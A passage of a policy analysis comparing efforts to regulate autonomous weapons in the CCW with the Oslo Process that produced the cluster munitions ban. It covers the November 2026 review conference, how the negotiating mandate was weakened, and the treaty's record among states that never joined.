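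Presenting the result a week later, the chair said the elements still required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and specified how people should exercise them. Austria regretted that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records both statements. The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 was harsher in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), reporting that wording on human control and protection had dropped out after three years of talks. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch also thought the text fell short of the progress made in the talks, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

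Russia's statement at the same meeting shows most clearly who bears the burden of proof. Its delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for new preventive restrictions and said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. Critics would therefore have to persuade Russia before any limit applied, and Russia would judge its own compliance. Britain took a similar position on cluster munitions in 2005.

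### Whether the strategy transfers

The best-known academic doubts come from the political scientists Rosert and Sauer in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020). They compared how the campaigns against autonomous weapons, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines presented the issue, whom they involved and which institutions they worked through. They concluded that the campaign against autonomous weapons was unlikely to get a binding treaty in the CCW because it had copied earlier successes without adapting to a different problem. Cluster munitions were not one of their cases, but most of the differences they found between autonomous weapons and the earlier weapons also exist between autonomous weapons and cluster munitions.

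One difference is that campaigners against mines and cluster munitions could show governments injured people and contaminated fields, while the campaign against autonomous weapons had no such evidence in 2013. States banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them widely in war, which shows that an advance ban is possible, but armed forces saw little use for those lasers.

Since then, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza have produced more evidence about related weapons than about autonomous ones. A UN commission of inquiry found in 2025 that Russian drones had killed nearly 150 civilians in and around Kherson. People flew those drones and could see their victims on live video. Both armies have fitted drones with software that keeps tracking a target when jamming cuts the radio link, but usually after a person has chosen the target. *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that an Israeli system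 called Lavender had marked some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. By the magazine's account, Lavender recommended targets and people approved them, so it falls outside the expert group's definition.

These cases give campaigners mixed support. Lavender, if the report is right, is close to Moyes and Roff's example of a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them to. Kherson shows that a person in full control can murder civilians, so human control alone does not protect them. Neither case establishes how much harm weapons do when they select their own targets. A UN panel reported in 2021 that drones of this kind had pursued retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, but it did not establish that they had killed anyone without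 an operator's direction.

A record like Lebanon's may also be harder to compile for autonomous weapons. Deminers could count unexploded M85s on the ground, but a drone's wreckage may not reveal whether a person or a program chose the target, and the drone's owner holds any logs. The July draft's requirement that systems be traceable could therefore matter as much as any ban, if states had to show the records to someone else.

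Autonomy is also a function found in many weapons. *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, a summary from IFSH, the Hamburg institute where Rosert works, gives their conclusion that states cannot ban autonomous weapons as a category and should instead require meaningful human control over the critical steps in choosing and attacking a target. Anyone can weigh a submunition and count how many are in a shell, but a software update may make a remotely piloted drone autonomous, and another may reverse the change.

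This is a serious difficulty for an Oslo-style definition, which has to specify what an owner must destroy. It is less serious for Article 36's scheme, which covers a wide range of systems and regulates how people use them rather than banning most of them. Rosert and Sauer's recommendation is close to what Moyes had proposed. The drawback is that inspectors could not check compliance by looking at a stockpile.

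Military value may be the hardest obstacle. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer thinks it is part of what makes regulation difficult, though still necessary and feasible. Governments hardly defended the usefulness of most cluster munitions in the Oslo Process, but they are unlikely to be as quiet about autonomous weapons. Russia already claims that these weapons have "big advantages" and can reduce harm under humanitarian law. If Russia took part, a reversed burden of proof would at least force it to produce evidence for this. But an Oslo-style negotiation might well exclude the systems that armed forces value most from a ban, as the Dublin conference did with sensor-fuzed shells.

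### A safeguard in one treaty, a danger in the next

The exclusion for those shells also creates a problem of principle. The CCM's negotiators treated a submunition's ability to detect and engage a single target object as a safeguard for civilians, whereas critics of autonomous weapons see target selection by sensor as the danger.

The conflict is a reasonable inference from the two texts. After a gun crew fires a SMArt 155 shell, its submunitions find and attack a vehicle without human intervention. If the vehicle has a crew, the attack is likely to kill them. The September 2026 definition, read in its ordinary meaning, covers the shell. The submunitions' ability to find and attack a target on their own helps to keep the shell outside the cluster munitions ban, but it would bring the shell within the scope of another treaty.

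Part of the conflict disappears when the sensor-fuzed shell is compared with what it replaced. A submunition that attacks one vehicle is safer than a shell full of M85s, even if its sensor is sometimes wrong. The gun crew also chooses a place and a moment, and the search then lasts only seconds. A loitering munition may search for an hour over ground that its user has never seen. Someone who cares about meaningful human control can accept the sensor-fuzed shell and reject the loitering munition, because the gun crew knows roughly what the sensor will find.

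Humanitarian law normally distinguishes objects from persons, so an exclusion for submunitions that engage a "target object" probably does not cover those that target people. The ICRC's proposals make a similar distinction. They would allow autonomous attacks on tanks, even with soldiers inside, but ban autonomous weapons that target the soldiers themselves.

The reasoning behind the exclusion for the SMArt 155 remains awkward for campaigners against autonomous weapons. It implies that a weapon becomes acceptable when it can pick out the right target, and engineers can work on that. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn that if the objection to autonomous weapons is that they cannot tell civilians from soldiers, the weapons become acceptable once they can. Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first, meaning that a machine should not decide to kill a person however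 accurate it is. The cluster munitions ban offers no precedent for that claim, since its supporters argued from the harm the weapons did to civilians. The maker of an anti-tank loitering munition could cite the exclusion as a precedent, though.

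## Negotiating outside the consensus forum, and what it costs

By 2023, Docherty thought the CCW had had its chance to produce a treaty on autonomous weapons. In an article for Just Security that year, she urged supporters of a treaty to find another forum and named four procedural features of the Oslo Process that they could copy. She had made the same case at greater length as lead author of Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action*, published in November 2022.

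### The rules of the Oslo Process

Participants had to commit to the goal. This mattered most at the end, when only governments that had endorsed the Wellington conference's declaration could negotiate in Dublin and the rest could only observe. Governments that wanted no ban therefore had no part in writing one. In the CCW, by contrast, Russia opposes any new rules on autonomous weapons but has as much say over them as Austria. Docherty argues that a common purpose let the Oslo governments get down to details early. They were less united than that suggests, since they were still arguing in Dublin about which weapons to ban, but they all wanted a treaty of some kind.

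The Oslo Declaration also set a deadline of the end of 2008, and the negotiators met it seven months early. The CCW's work on autonomous weapons had no deadline. Human Rights Watch reports that in July 2022 the expert group could not agree on whether to meet for 10 or 20 days the following year.

In Dublin, delegates could vote if they failed to agree. Changes of substance needed a two-thirds majority, procedural decisions needed a simple majority, and the conference president could put the whole treaty to a vote. Nobody called for a vote, but a government holding out for an exclusion knew that the others might outvote it, so it had a reason to settle. Norway and six other governments, known as the core group, also kept control of the text and revised it after each conference, instead of following the UN habit of putting every delegation's preferred wording into the draft in square brackets.

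Finally, the process included campaigners and survivors, who could speak throughout the negotiations but could not formally propose wording or adopt the treaty. Dozens of people injured by cluster munitions or mines took part, and the UN Development Programme ran a Norwegian fund that helped poorer countries attend. CCW meetings have been less open to campaigners. In July 2022 Russia and India interrupted a campaigner who was commenting on a draft report, and in May 2023 Russia insisted that observers leave the informal sessions, over the objections of 21 states.

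Human Rights Watch found the same features in the negotiations for the 1997 mine ban treaty and, with some differences, in those for the 2017 nuclear weapons ban. It uses the second case as a model for negotiating through the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. There, 123 states voted in 2016 to convene a conference, which needed about four weeks of meetings to produce a treaty. The Netherlands voted against the final text, and under a consensus rule its vote would have blocked adoption. The Assembly route also had drawbacks, since no nuclear-armed state took part and the conference excluded campaigners and the ICRC from the meetings that settled the final wording.

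All three cases are successes, and Human Rights Watch examines no failed attempts to negotiate outside a stalled forum, so its report does not show how often the method works. Nobody used the voting rule in Dublin, so any claim about its effect is an inference, though a reasonable one. The evidence about the CCW is stronger, and the convention's own members added to it in November 2026.

### The November 2026 conference

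The CCW's Seventh Review Conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November in Geneva. A month earlier, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed a mandate for treaty negotiations. They wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Four of the seven had belonged to the Oslo Process's core group. So had Peru, whose ambassador, Elmer Schialer, chaired the committee responsible for the mandate. On 23 October he proposed a slower version, with 30 days of negotiations over two years and a draft protocol in 2028.

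On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

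Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. The mandate then shrank over the last two days, mostly in private. The sequence below comes from Løvold's newsletter article *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but he gives the wording at each stage.

| Time | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
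| Thursday evening | All operative parts in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
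| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappears |
| Saturday morning, as adopted | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. The United States had made clear before the conference that it preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines. Løvold's headline blames both countries, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) adds Israel. But in Løvold's account of the final hours, only Russia objects to particular words, and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) also names Russia as the country that blocked negotiations. The American delegation may not have needed to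 use its veto.

The pro-treaty states gave way repeatedly because the alternative was no mandate. Whether they gained anything is debatable. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presents the result as a beginning, while Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, treats it as a failure. The expert group's previous mandate, from 2023, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The new mandate, with a report due in 2028, covers the instrument itself, which is a small advance.

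Diplomats do use "elaborate" to mean drafting a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted it five years later. The loss of the word "protocol" matters more, because the CCW makes binding rules by adopting protocols. The expert group could meet its 2028 deadline with a voluntary code, and even that would need Russia's consent.

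Some press coverage slightly understated the CCW's record. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) repeats a statement from *The Guardian* that the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. This overlooks Protocol V of 2003, which binds the states that have joined it. But Protocol V does not restrict the use of any particular weapon, and the statement is true of rules that do. CCW members last agreed on such a rule in May 1996, when they tightened the protocol on mines.

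### Why nobody has left yet

Løvold concludes that states serious about new rules will have to pursue them outside the consensus forum. By early December, however, no government appeared to have followed Norway's 2006 example by announcing its own negotiations.

One reason may be that the pro-treaty states had tied their plans to the CCW. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate "within the CCW" on the basis of the expert group's text. A year later that group had grown to more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The 163 votes in October exceed the 123 that launched the nuclear weapons conference, but they were for talks in Geneva on "an instrument". Some of those governments, particularly allies of the United States, would probably not vote to move the talks.

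They would also have to agree on what participants must sign up to. The Oslo Declaration's phrase "unacceptable harm" was loose enough for Britain to accept but still strict enough for the campaigners. "Meaningful human control" might work the same way, since governments that disagree about which weapons lack it could all endorse the phrase. Survivors would be harder to recruit, although by October press reports had linked autonomous weapons to civilian deaths in Ukraine.

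### The cluster munitions ban without the major powers

The usual objection to leaving the CCW is that the countries with the most weapons won't follow. Human Rights Watch answers that more than half of the states that stockpiled cluster munitions, and two-thirds of producers and users, took part in the Oslo Process. Those are proportions of countries rather than of weapons, and the United States, Russia and China have still not joined the resulting treaty.

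The absent powers still influenced the text. Allies of the United States worried that their officers would break the law by serving alongside American forces, so the negotiators in Dublin added Article 21, which allows parties to join military operations with non-parties that may use cluster munitions. The article also obliges parties to discourage that use, and it is not obvious how a government can do both in the same headquarters.

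The latest figures on the treaty come from *Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*, the campaign's annual survey, as summarised by Mines Action Canada (2026) and Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). The CCM has 112 parties, and another 12 states have signed without ratifying. Forty-two parties have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. The survey has no confirmed case of a party using, making or transferring the weapon since joining. Mali is a party, and cluster munitions were used in the north of the country in May 2026, but the researchers could not establish who used them.

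The record of states outside the treaty is much worse. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions during the survey period. The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, at least 927 of them in Ukraine. Eighteen countries still make cluster munitions or reserve the right to. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them, but in September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to produce them for the United States.

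In May 2023, Docherty cited NATO members' refusal to give Ukraine cluster munitions as a sign of the treaty's influence. Less than six weeks later, the United States agreed to send them. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025) reports at least seven American transfers between July 2023 and October 2024.

A larger transfer may follow. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it was prepared to let Türkiye pass American-made cluster munitions to Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye Seeks to Transfer US Cluster Munitions to Ukraine* (2026) lists 47,000 artillery shells with 180 submunitions each, 8.46 million in total. That equals nearly 5 per cent of the submunitions the treaty's parties have destroyed since 2008. Handicap International notes that the plan involves a private company from Bulgaria, which is a party to the treaty. According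 to IntelliNews' *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*, the two governments were still negotiating around early September.

The treaty also lost a member when Lithuania's withdrawal, the first by any state, took effect on 6 March 2025. Lithuania had no cluster munitions, but its government said it needed every available means of deterring Russia. At least 47 countries condemned the decision. Five of Russia's neighbours, including Lithuania, have since abandoned the mine ban treaty, but no other state had left the CCM by September 2026.

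### The rival protocol of 2011

The major possessors once offered to accept limits. In November 2011 the CCW's Fourth Review Conference considered a protocol that the United States had pushed hard for. It would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. Governments could have kept newer ones in service if no more than 1 per cent of their submunitions failed or if they had a safeguard such as a self-destruct device, and could have kept the rest for up to 12 years. The Oslo Process had rejected this failure-rate test, which the M85 would have passed.

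The protocol failed because supporters of the CCM refused to join a consensus. Costa Rica read a statement on behalf of 50 states calling the text unacceptable, and the ICRC and the campaigners also opposed it. They feared that a second, weaker treaty would legitimize weapons the CCM had banned. According to the United States, the protocol would also have immediately banned more than two million US cluster munitions, about a third of the country's stock, which the CCM did not require it to give up.

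In a 2022 report, Human Rights Watch blames the consensus rule for the CCW's failure to produce any rules on cluster munitions. That is fair for 2006, but in 2011 the rule worked in the campaigners' favour. It helps whichever side can accept having no agreement. The pro-treaty states will have the same veto over anything the expert group produces by 2028, and they may face the same choice between a weak text that Russia and the United States accept and no text at all. They would have more to lose by refusing this time, because in 2011 they already had a strong treaty to protect and on autonomous weapons they have none.

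### Whether stigma restrains the countries outside

Human Rights Watch argues that a treaty can stigmatise a weapon and so affect governments that never join, and there is some evidence for this. The United States has made only one confirmed cluster munition attack since 2003, in Yemen, although the Monitor lists an unverified allegation about Iran in 2026. Textron stopped making the CBU-105 in 2016, citing the political climate as well as weak orders. UN News (2025) reports that 18 countries have given up production. In December 2025, 25 states outside the CCM voted for the General Assembly's annual resolution supporting it.

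Lack of need would explain part of this equally well, since for most of the two decades after 2003 the United States was fighting insurgents, who offered few suitable targets. The war in Ukraine is a better test of stigma because governments wanted the weapon. In 2023 Ukraine was running out of artillery shells, and the United States sent it cluster shells from its stocks. President Biden called the decision very difficult, and Britain, Canada and Spain publicly distanced themselves from it. The stigma made the transfer politically awkward but did not prevent it.

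The stigma against cluster munitions appears to have weakened since. In December 2025 the United States voted against the annual resolution for the first time, joined only by Russia. Congress let the objection period for the deal to send Turkish cluster munitions to Ukraine pass without formal opposition. Bianet's *Turkey plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, US Congress records show* notes that Türkiye had long declared that it would neither use nor transfer such weapons. When the plan became public, Turkish officials denied that state arms companies were involved. The denial might reflect embarrassment about the weapon or fear of Russia, which threatened "serious damage" to relations.

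Sceptics say that a ban without the main users binds only those who need the weapon least. Lithuania is their best example, since it gave up nothing by joining and left once it thought the weapon might be useful. France, which had little use for most of its stock, also fits. Britain fits the argument less well, because it defended the M85 until a few months before Dublin and then gave up its whole stock. The treaty therefore constrained at least one serious military power. But Britain has not since fought a war in which it badly needed the weapon, so nobody knows how it would behave under pressure like Ukraine's.

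A stigma against autonomous weapons would be harder to maintain from the start, because armed forces at war already want them. A treaty written outside the CCW would probably do little to stop Russia from using such weapons in the present war. It could still govern which weapons its parties buy and how they use them, and this would constrain the European armies now ordering drones if their governments joined.
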